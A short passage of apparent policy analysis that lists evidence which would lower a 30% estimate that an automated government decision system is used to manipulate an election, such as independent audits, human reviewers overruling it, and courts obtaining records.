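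Murray and colleagues prefer numerical predictions because a claim that AI will "significantly" increase a risk is hard to prove wrong. The republic's analysts should write down before the election what would make them lower their estimates, for example:

- The auditor reruns 1,000 stopped claims, changing only the claimant's district, and the decisions stay the same.
- Reviewers regularly reject the system's recommendations, and managers accept those rejections.
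- Courts get complete records within days from someone other than the supplier or the president's office.
- Nearly all wrongly removed voters are back on the roll before the election.

If courts can get complete records independently, the 30% estimate no longer applies, because it depends on the system controlling the evidence. The election result would be a much weaker test, because a president can win without cheating or cheat and still lose.
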